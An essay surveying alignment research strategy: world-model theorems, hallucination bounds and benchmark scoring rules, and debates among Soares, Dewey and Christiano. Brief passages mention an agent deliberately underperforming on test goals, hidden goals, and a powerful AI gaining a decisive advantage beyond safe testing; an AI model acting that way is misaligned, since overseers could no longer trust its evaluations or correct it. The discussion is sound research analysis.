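Some agents plan with a world model. For every state *s*, action *a* and next state *s*′, the model gives the probability *P* that taking *a* in *s* leads to *s*′. Other agents, called *model-free*, learn directly which actions to take. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models, because an agent can always consult the world itself.

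In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently competent agent must learn a world model, whatever its architecture or training. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change.

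The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Somebody who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate each probability *P* with an error of at most

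√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

Suppose an action works half the time, and an agent succeeds at its goals at least half as often as the best possible agent (*δ* = 0.5). If it does so for goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.1. For goals of depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.01. Even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The proof contains a procedure for extracting the model. Imagine a robot with a sticky door, and suppose we want to know how often the door opens when the robot pushes it. We offer the robot two ways to succeed, both of which involve pushing the door 100 times:

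- Press a red button first, and then have the door open at most *r* times.
- Press a blue button first, and then have the door open more than *r* times.

If the door opens 30% of the time, a robot that picks the more likely alternative presses blue when *r* is 29 and red when *r* is 30. By raising *r* from zero until the robot switches, we can learn that the door opens about 30% of the time without looking inside the robot or watching the door. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, which is why *δ* appears in the bound.

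Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

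The result doesn't cover short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to produce its goal state, but it doesn't have to estimate the probability that the action will succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect short-sighted agent's policy places no useful limit on these probabilities, so the agent doesn't need a world model, though it might have one.

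### What the world-model theorem is good for

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to find out what it has learned. A network's policy depends on that activity, so if the network meets the theorem's conditions, its activity must contain the information in a world model. This gives researchers a reason to look for a world model in a model-free system. Some safety proposals require a predictive model to check an agent's plans before it acts, and the extraction procedure could supply one that improves as the agent becomes more capable.

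The bound is weakest for rare events, which matter a great deal for safety. If an action causes a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, then even for a perfect agent with goals of depth 101, the bound allows an error of about 0.0014, or 14 times the true probability. The theorem also shows only that the policy encodes the information, and Richens and colleagues add that the agent might not use it for planning.

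A bigger limitation for alignment is that the extraction procedure recovers the world model from the agent's policy and a known goal, while alignment researchers often fear that a system has a goal they don't know about. The extracted model might also be wrong if the agent deliberately did badly on the test goals, because it would then fail the competence condition.

Richens and colleagues argue that their result encourages designs with explicit world models and removes a main motivation for model-free methods, since nobody can avoid the difficulty of learning a world model. But the theorem holds for both kinds of design, so an engineer choosing between them still has to compare things like training cost and how easily people can inspect the resulting system, as the critics would predict.

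The idea has already reached people who build systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which develops a language model to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, cites a 2025 proof that general agents must learn world models. It explores both keeping the simulator separate from the agent and combining them in one model. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either option, and there were also practical reasons for the project, so the citation is only weak evidence that the theorem changed what anyone built.

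An older result shows the risk of reading too much into such theorems. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, which became famous for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem instead shows that a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must, under strong assumptions, have a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic, but it need not contain any information about the world.

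### A lower bound on false answers

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call *hallucination*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns to match the probabilities of a large body of text. The analysis doesn't assume that the model is a transformer, or even that it predicts one word at a time.

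They turn the production of answers into a yes-or-no test. Let *V* be the set of valid answers and *E* the set of plausible but wrong ones. Half of the test consists of valid answers drawn from the training data, and the other half consists of wrong answers picked at random. The language model counts as calling an answer valid if it gives that answer a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues proved that

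error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *c*.

The last term, *c*, measures poor *calibration*. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers above the cut-off and those answers' share of the training data.

The factor of 2 arises because each wrong answer makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. A model that misclassifies a wrong answer gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it produces that answer at least twice as often as the answer appears in the test. The other two terms allow for valid answers that the model rejects.

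For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a perfectly calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the test, it must give wrong answers at least 20% − 2/364, or about 19.5%, of the time.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a further theorem replaces the misclassification rate with the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which researchers can count. It builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the theorem's correction terms lower the guaranteed error rate to about 18%.

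The bound implies hallucination only for well-calibrated models, and developers can measure calibration. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of the text, so *c* is large and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Pretraining pushes *c* towards zero, because a model with a large *c* could reduce its training error by rescaling some of its probabilities.

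Given this bound, developers can count the facts that appear only once in the training data. They also have reason not to expect error-free data to solve the problem, because Kalai and colleagues found that the bound holds even if the data contain no errors and include plenty of examples of "I don't know". Later training has to make the model depart from the probabilities it learned from the text.

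Architecture still matters because it affects the misclassification rate. An old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't use a pronoun from earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of." It must get at least half of such cases wrong. As with Carnot's limit, the inequality is the same for every system, but an engineer needs facts about a particular system to apply it.

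### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests hinder this effort by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 points, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

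They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, guessing pays when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Here are two imaginary models that know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions, one of which guesses at the rest:

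| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

Real models show the same pattern. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

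This argument is even more general than the bound, since it applies equally to students taking an exam. It gives benchmark writers a reason to change their benchmarks, though it doesn't help an engineer choose an architecture. Some school and university entrance exams have penalized wrong answers for years. Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating the penalty in the question and using such penalties in the main benchmarks.

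### Tests of the proposed scoring rule

In the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple method of reducing hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, compared its two answers, and declined to give a final answer if they disagreed.

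Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty tested. With a penalty of 1, Gemini's average rose from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question. The method differed slightly when there was no penalty, because the models then had to pick the better of their two answers instead of declining.

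The four models also declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the extra method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Smaller models seem to respond mainly to the wording of the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, and in the wrong direction.

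Moon then told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that likelihood with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Applying the threshold outside the model, to an adjusted measure of its confidence, made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But a confidence measure adjusted on one set of questions worked less well on another.

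Other tests gave similar results. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train a model on random thresholds. The model's hallucination rate barely changed with the threshold, and the researchers who tried this blamed the difficulty of learning a consistent strategy from so many targets.

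These findings don't refute the argument about incentives, which predicts what developers will select for over time, not how an existing model will react to a new sentence in its prompt. Nobody has yet observed what happens when the main leaderboards change their scoring. The general argument identified a cause that developers can change, but researchers have had to experiment on particular models to find out how to make a model follow a threshold.

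### Soares's unlimited computer

Nate Soares made the historical argument for this kind of theory when he explained MIRI's approach in 2015. He proposed choosing research problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the task were much easier, for instance if they had unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. He expected solutions to such problems to help with future AI systems "regardless of their architecture".

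His example is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Researchers already knew, in principle, how to use such a computer to earn a high score from an indestructible box. The program, which works roughly like AIXI, considers every possible short program as an explanation of the box, discards those that contradict its observations, and takes the actions that the remaining ones predict will score best, weighting simpler explanations more heavily.

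The computer isn't given a score for the amount of diamond, so it would have to look inside its predictions and count the carbon atoms bonded to four others. But an arbitrary program that predicts sensory data has no part labelled "carbon". The computer would also have to keep the same goal after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares concluded that researchers lacked some basic ideas as well as computing power.

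He also argued that testing can't replace understanding. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an electronic oscillator. One of the resulting circuits acted as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed this.

Developers have since built language models that can discuss carbon atoms and covalent bonds, without first solving the diamond problem for an unlimited computer. This weakens the idea that practical work must wait for a solution in principle. But Soares had allowed that engineers can get far without theory. He was mainly concerned with reliability, and a model that can explain what diamond is may still not pursue it when asked.

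### Chess, computation and probability

Soares supported his approach with cases in which theory came before practice, such as computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by working backwards from the end of every possible game. He estimated that there were about 10^120 games, far too many for any computer to work through. But he also described a practical version that looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions. Deep Blue used a far more developed form of it to beat the world champion in 1997.

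In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what machines can compute. Turing showed that a single machine could carry out any computation given the right instructions. Mathematicians had run into paradoxes about probability for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov gave the theory its modern axioms in 1933. Engineers now use probability theory in systems with very different designs, and generalization bounds for neural networks depend on it.

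These cases show that theory can be useful long before anyone knows the details of a machine, but MIRI's list contains only successes, so we can't use it to judge how often this happens. Chess was also unusually easy, since its rules define exactly what counts as winning. Much of the difficulty in alignment is that nobody has an equally exact definition of what people want.

### Shannon's limit for noisy channels

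Another of Shannon's results fits the defenders' argument even better. In 1948, he studied how to send messages through a channel that corrupts some of the signal. Suppose a channel flips 11% of the bits at random. A sender could transmit each bit three times and let the receiver take the majority, which reduces the error rate to about 3.4% but makes the message three times as long. Reducing errors further seems to require more repetition, and therefore ever slower transmission.

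Shannon proved that this slowdown is unnecessary. If a channel flips each bit with probability *p*, its *capacity* is

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

message bits per transmitted bit. At any rate below *C*, some code makes errors as rare as the sender likes, provided that the blocks of data are long enough. At any rate above *C*, no code can. With *p* = 11%, the capacity is almost exactly one half, so the sender needs only slightly more than two transmitted bits for each bit of the message.

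Shannon's proof considers codes chosen at random and shows that their average error rate is low, so at least one of them must be good. However, a receiver that decoded a random code for 1,000-bit messages by brute force would have to compare what it received with 2^1000 possibilities. Shannon had set a target for every code but had not supplied a practical one.

Practical codes took decades to develop. Robert Gallager invented a promising family of codes in the early 1960s, but computers were too slow to use them and most engineers forgot them. In 1993, Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima introduced *turbo codes*, which combine two simple codes with a scrambled copy of the message. They reported about one error per 100,000 bits while using about 17% more energy per bit than the theoretical minimum (0.7 decibels above Shannon's limit).

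During those 45 years, engineers could measure how far each code fell short of the limit and knew a better one was possible. Few results about agents provide a comparable measure. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is a fairly close equivalent, since developers can compare it with a model's error rate.

### Dewey's objection

In 2017, Daniel Dewey examined MIRI's research. He then led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded MIRI. He understood MIRI to be seeking sets of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning or decision-making, chosen because the axioms or their consequences are desirable. He had found no case in which anyone used such a set to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one.

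AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the prediction method it relies on, were the obvious candidates. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He gave this little weight, because inspiring researchers is a much weaker benefit than the one he thought MIRI was promising.

Dewey also suspected that the axioms would take too much computation to apply, and that practical approximations might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. For example, someone might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how the network works or when it fails.

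He tentatively put the chance that this research would apply to advanced AI at 25%. Given how few AI researchers supported it, he put the chance that a mature version would significantly help align such systems at 20% if people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other approaches to succeed without it, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still favoured funding some of the work, partly because few others would. He also accepted that the lack of precedents might reflect a lack of effort.

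Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using, such as searching through possible futures and preferring simple explanations. He thought Shannon's and Turing's work and Bayesian probability were better examples of useful theory. He also compared mistakes in the early design of AI to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That decision was still causing security flaws decades later.

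The reply doesn't answer Dewey's narrower point. Shannon's coding theorem and Turing's theory of computation are useful, but neither is a complete description of how an AI system should reason. No clear counterexample seems to have appeared since. By 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues had already built an approximation of AIXI that learned a simplified version of Pac-Man and some other small games, but modern AI systems were not developed from it.

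Among later work, Thornley's training method for shutdown comes closest to contradicting Dewey's claim, but Thornley used a single axiom to choose a feature to train and did not describe an ideal reasoner. The method counts against the broader claim that axiomatic theory never leads to a method, but Dewey did not make that claim.

### The present case for agent foundations

Some current research in agent foundations avoids Dewey's objection by assuming that an agent performs well at some range of tasks and trying to prove what must then be true of it. Researchers don't have to assume that the agent follows axioms of rationality, which existing systems often break, and they can measure competence, unlike ideal rationality.

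Dovetail Research, an agent foundations group, is extending the world-model theorem in this way. The original proof covered only agents that never choose at random and that can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, provided that the agent's chance of success is always more than half the best possible chance. Cifuentes describes finding out whether an agent has a model of its surroundings as a fundamental step towards understanding its capabilities and limits.

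This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which often choose actions with some randomness and rarely observe their whole environment. But the extended theorem gives a looser estimate of the world model. Cifuentes compares this to tests for prime numbers, where a randomized method can succeed with less insight into the problem than a deterministic one.

Cifuentes also found a simpler way to question agents that don't act at random. With the sticky door, we could have the robot choose between the door opening once and the door staying shut several times in a row. If a perfect robot prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row, the door must open between about 28% and 32% of the time. With this method, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the original bound of 1/√*n*.

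The theorem's extension to hidden states implies that a competent agent must encode the probabilities of moving between states even if they all look the same to it. This is because the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. The best strategy in the proof is to choose the right first action and then wander at random until the relevant events occur.

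Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals mention only what the agent can observe, since an agent that sees nothing useful can then be perfect without knowing the underlying world. It might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy. Engineers usually care about speed, and they often have to judge success by what they or the system can observe. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world an agent must model under those conditions.

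## How much to assume about systems not yet built

Researchers can experiment only on AI systems that already exist, so any work on more powerful ones starts from assumptions about them. Stronger assumptions let researchers prove more and learn more from each experiment, but they are also more likely to be false, in which case the conclusions may not apply. The 2023 forum essay that makes the critics' case for a science of deep learning calls this a tradeoff between *tractability*, how easily research can make progress, and *robustness*, how well its results survive surprises.

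The essay recommends assuming that future systems will be neural networks, a position between two alternatives. Assuming that they will resemble the language models of 2023 is too strong, because methods that developers found by trial and error on those models could fail on their successors. But an alignment method probably has to depend on details of the system it aligns, so it is not enough to assume only that future systems will be agents of some kind.

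This middle assumption may be safer than the one about agents. Much early work in agent foundations treated future systems as expected utility maximizers, which they may not be. Another critic found that this work also assumes that one can separate an agent's way of deciding from its picture of the world, that its way of deciding is short enough for people to understand, and that it approaches an ideal theory as the agent becomes more capable. A language model uses the same parameters to decide and to represent the world. The newer theorems about world models don't rely on these assumptions, so the criticism applies mainly to older work.

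### Regularities that hold for neural networks

The essay's examples show what the middle course might produce. In one of them, researchers in Max Tegmark's laboratory proposed that a network learns a series of separate skills, with the most useful ones first. Suppose the *k*th skill removes an amount of error proportional to 1/*k*². A network that has learned the first *n* skills then has a remaining error of about

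1/(*n* + 1)² + 1/(*n* + 2)² + ... ≈ 1/*n*,

so learning twice as many skills halves the error. This would explain why error falls along a smooth curve even if the network acquires each skill abruptly.

Some researchers fear that a network will suddenly acquire a simple core of general intelligence late in training. The essay argues that if that core consisted of a few very useful skills, the network should have learned them early. This inference has a gap, because a skill that is useless without several others could still come late. The essay concedes that other researchers dispute such findings. But anyone can test the proposal on networks that exist today, which is the main attraction of this kind of research.

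Another example is singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study which solutions training tends to find. The essay expresses hope that the theory will help developers control how a network generalizes. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on FAR AI's website, gives a reason to expect practical uses, namely that every alignment technique developers use looks like an ordinary deep learning technique with different data. An opponent of this research has pointed out that several branches of academic machine learning already study why networks work, so an extra alignment researcher might add less there than elsewhere.

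### Weighing the options

The choice between the three assumptions resembles a bet. The expected progress from a line of research is

the chance that its assumption holds × the progress it makes if the assumption holds.

Let *q* be the chance that the systems that matter will have a new architecture, unlike that of today's language models. Suppose that half of the possible new architectures are still neural networks. The assumption about language models then holds with probability 1 − *q*, and the one about neural networks with probability 1 − *q*/2. Suppose also that the assumption about agents always holds. All the numbers in this table are invented:

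| Assumption | Progress if it holds | Expected progress if *q* = 10% | If *q* = 50% | If *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like today's language models | 10 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Neural networks | 7 | 6.65 | 5.25 | 3.85 |
| Agents of some kind | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With these figures, research on today's language models is best if *q* is below about 46%, research on neural networks is best if *q* is between about 46% and 86%, and research on agents in general is best if *q* is higher than that.

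Critics would dispute the figure of 4 for research on agents. If it were below 3.5, that research would never rank first, even if a new architecture were certain, because half of the new architectures would still be neural networks. The two sides could therefore agree on the chance of a new architecture and still disagree about what to study.

The calculation also assumes that the hundredth researcher on a topic adds as much as the first. If progress instead grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the best division gives each topic a share proportional to the square of its expected progress. At *q* = 50%, about 36% of researchers should then study language models, 40% neural networks and 23% agents in general, even though agents in general come last in that column of the table.

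A reader of the essay raised a different problem. People may first have to align a transformer smarter than they are, which may then write a successor that works quite differently, such as a hand-coded search program. The successor would have to be aligned too. The reader added that stopping progress before this second change would be as hard as stopping it now, before the first.

Under this reply, general theory has a role even if the first superintelligent system is a neural network. Suppose each change has a 50% chance of going well, so the chance that both do is 25%. Research on neural networks might raise the first figure to 90%, which gives 45%. A general theory that raised both to only 70% would give 49%. These numbers are invented too, and the calculation assumes that the two changes are independent. If an aligned transformer could do the research its successor needs, success with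 the first change would improve the odds of the second.

### Christiano's case for studying known methods

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that alignment researchers should focus on *prosaic AGI*, his term for a system that can replicate human behaviour but that developers build without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought the most likely route was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

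Christiano disagreed with people who say it is too early to work on alignment because nobody knows what powerful AI will look like. He argued that if prosaic AGI is plausible, researchers may already know, and that if they can't do useful work on it now, that is itself a problem. He expected alignment research to become several times more efficient once prosaic AGI arrived, but he thought researchers would still need to find the missing ideas.

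He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, which he considered high enough to justify working on it given the stakes. He also expected the lessons to carry over to other kinds of AI that use some of the same techniques. Advanced AI is more likely to be built with known methods if it arrives soon, and he guessed that an hour of alignment research is perhaps ten times as important if it arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later.

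Some agent foundations researchers agree that timing affects how useful their work will be. Jeremy Gillen, a member of a new team in the field, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. Gillen thinks the same of most AI safety research and gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

Christiano also put a limit on how much ignorance of the details could cost. Suppose some unknown detail has three possible values, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the worst case, each value requires a completely different approach to alignment, so work on one is useless for the others. A researcher who bets on the likeliest value has a 50% chance that every hour of work counts and a 50% chance that none does. On average, an hour is worth half an hour of well-directed work. Knowing the detail in advance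 would make every hour count, so it would speed up research by a factor of 2. In general,

speedup ≤ 1 / (probability of the likeliest value).

If the approaches overlap, some work on the wrong value is still useful, so the speedup is smaller. Christiano expected the most important details to be large-scale architectural decisions, which have relatively few possible values.

The bound depends on assumptions that Christiano left implicit, including that research is equally fast whichever value is true. If research went 5/3 times as fast under the second value as under the first, and 5/2 times as fast under the third, a bet on any of the three would yield the same average progress, and knowing the true value would triple it.

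Another is that average progress is what matters. Suppose one value has a probability of 50% and fifty others have 1% each. The bound is still 2, but a researcher who had to finish the right approach, and who completed approaches one at a time starting with the most likely, would take nearly 14 times as long on average as one who already knew which was right. The bound is therefore a better guide to whether early work is worth doing than to whether it will be ready on time.

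Christiano's own proposals were meant to depend little on such details. He wrote that finding any plausible approach that works "for any setting of unknown details" would be a big accomplishment. He therefore narrowed the scope by assuming how developers would build AI, then looked for an approach that was general within that scope. This precaution turned out to be sensible, because researchers introduced the transformer a year later, in 2017, and an approach tied to the leading architectures of 2016 would have needed revision within a few years.

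### Soares on the first real use

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares argues that trial and error won't be enough for alignment. An AI system may eventually be able to do science on its own and use the results to gain a decisive advantage. Developers can test it before then, but they can't safely test what it does once it has that option. Soares compares this to making a man mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse power over a country. The townspeople can still overrule him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence about what he would do with an army.

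A theory of how the system thinks might help developers build tests that put it in the same state as a real opportunity would. But they would be relying on the theory to judge that the test resembles the real thing. The first real use of the system would then also be the first real test of the theory, and theories of complicated systems often fail when conditions change. Newton's mechanics, for example, passed a vast number of tests at ordinary speeds. It underestimates momentum by less than one part in a billion at the speed of a satellite, but by about 13% at half the speed of light.

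Soares's argument supports deeper understanding, but not necessarily more general theory. The evidence he asks for includes writing small programs by hand that do what trained networks do, and predicting a network's strange failures before anyone sees them. Both require detailed knowledge of particular systems. The example of Newton's mechanics even counts against relying on generality, because Newton stated his laws for all bodies at all speeds and they still failed where nobody had tested them.

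Developers have made rapid progress without this kind of understanding. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind describes modern AI as the product of "performance-driven iteration" rather than established theory. Soares would say that this method produces capable systems but gives no assurance about how they will behave. He also expected a better understanding of AI to make systems more powerful before it made them safe, so he favoured stopping the race to superintelligence over pausing it for research.

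### Why the best balance varies

One reader answered Soares with the example of the Wright brothers. In the winter of 1901 the brothers began to doubt the published data on aerodynamics, so they built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 wings. By the end of 1902 they had made over a thousand glides, and they turned to the engine only after that. They could learn from gliders because adding an engine doesn't change how a wing produces lift. Soares worries that a powerful AI system differs from its weaker predecessors in the respect that matters, because it has options they lacked.

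The philosopher Collin Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, describes a more general version of this difficulty. Scientists want models that they can build from and test against available data, and they also want models that apply in many settings. Achieving either aim tends to make the other harder, but Rice doesn't consider this a strict tradeoff. How best to handle it depends on the systems and the measuring tools, as three of his cases show:

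- Kenneth Wilson ran eight experiments on beetles that lay their eggs on seeds, to find out how many eggs a female should lay at once. The measurements let him compare rival models closely, but they came from one population, so the fitted models are hard to apply to other species.
- Ronald Fisher proved a theorem about natural selection that he could apply to any population. It relies on the growth rate of each genotype (each combination of genes). Fisher conceded that nobody could measure all these rates, since a population often has more possible genotypes than members.
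- Physicists who study materials often use quantities at a scale between single atoms and the whole object. These quantities last long enough to measure, and they depend little on atomic details, so the same model fits many materials.

Experiments on a particular language model resemble Wilson's work with beetles. Theorems about agents with arbitrary utility functions are closer to Fisher's, since nobody can yet measure such a function in a neural network. Researchers in the science of deep learning are betting that networks also have properties that, like the physicists' intermediate quantities, are easy to measure and similar across designs. The way error falls as networks grow is a good candidate. It is much less clear that a network's goals are easy to measure and similar across designs, though alignment researchers need to know about goals more than about error.

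Agent foundations has an extreme shortage of experiments. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) explains that researchers can't experiment on powerful agents because none exist, and that building one to study would be too dangerous. Altair also thinks that existing models don't display the phenomenon researchers want to understand. If that is right, experiments on those models can't replace general theory. But researchers who ignore today's models are giving up the best evidence available if those models already show a weaker form of the phenomenon.

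### How much has changed since 2023

In 2023 the leading language models were transformers. After pretraining, developers adjusted them using people's judgments of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later models have kept most of this design. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, last updated April 2026) finds models from GPT-2 (2019) to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 surprisingly similar in structure. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* also classes the closed models GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 as transformers.

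Many large models now use a *mixture of experts*. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model sends each word-piece to only a few of them. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common pattern behind several leading open models. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each word-piece, with 8 of its 256 experts active at a time. Google's GShard had already combined the idea with the transformer in 2020.

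A bigger departure concerns attention, the operation in which a transformer compares each word-piece with the ones before it. Attention takes a lot of memory and computation for long texts. In three of every four layers, Solar Open 2, a Korean model, replaces it with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model can handle a million word-pieces with about a quarter of the memory and computation that full attention would need. Whether hybrids with state-space layers will become standard is unsettled, according to the survey of mixture-of-experts designs.

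By December 2026, the collection that Raschka describes in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* held diagrams of 93 models, including conventional transformers, mixtures of experts and hybrids. All three kinds are neural networks. The gallery draws on published reports and settings, so it can't show how the strongest closed models of late 2026 are built.

Developers have changed training by adding stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Solar Open 2, for example, went through pretraining on 10 trillion tokens and then extra training for long tasks as an agent. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from AISI and the research group Timaeus launched in June 2026, still calls RLHF the primary alignment technique.

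The assumption that future systems will be neural networks has therefore held so far among systems with public designs. The narrower assumption that they will resemble the models of 2023 has held fairly well for architecture but less well for training. Even when two systems share an architecture, findings about one may not apply to the other. In the distillation experiments, for instance, hidden traits mostly failed to pass between transformers with different starting points.

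This record gives only a rough idea of how long the similarity will last. Suppose each year has the same unknown chance of bringing a break with the current architecture, and that before 2019 every value of that chance seemed equally likely. After *n* years without a break, the probability of another *m* years without one is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

With *n* = 7, the chance of a break is about 11% within one year and 38% within five. In the invented example, both figures favour research on today's language models. But the formula assumes future years will be like past ones. If AI systems made research five times as fast, each calendar year would count as five, and the chance of a break within five years would rise to about 76%. Defenders of general theory worry most about such a period, and seven years of human-led research are weak evidence about it.

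### Whether AI-written proofs favour general theory

In 2026 some researchers began to argue that AI had made theoretical work on alignment take much less effort. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, report that AI tools can turn a high-level sketch into a rigorous proof. Resolution points to an AI system's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a 1946 geometry problem, as a sign that automated alignment research may now be possible. It argues that theory suits automation because proofs offer a way to screen out false progress. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution adds that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than research aimed only at raising scores on experimental measures.

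Proofs that a computer can check also address an earlier complaint that AI invents fake proofs. A participant in *What kind of alignment research do you hope to speed up anyway?* thought AI could help with a mathematical theory of agents if it did this less. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which presents open problems to mathematicians, points them to a collection of results in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof.

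Mathematics involves more than proving theorems, however. Resolution itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part, and it says that AI systems still have worse judgment about this than the best human researchers. In the March 2026 discussion *AI for agent foundations etc*, one researcher called language models "almost always useless" for anything novel, though this was before many of the year's mathematical results. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to speed up its research with AI, but Gillen doesn't know how much this will help.

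General theories may have particular trouble with definitions. A commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum discussion, considers many problems in agent foundations either badly defined or too hard to solve. One such problem is how to say what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. There is no agreed list of properties that an answer should have. The commenter also warns that proofs about arbitrary programs are usually infeasible because programs are so varied, and that progress comes from areas with more structure. This is close to the critics' original complaint, which proving theorems faster doesn't resolve.

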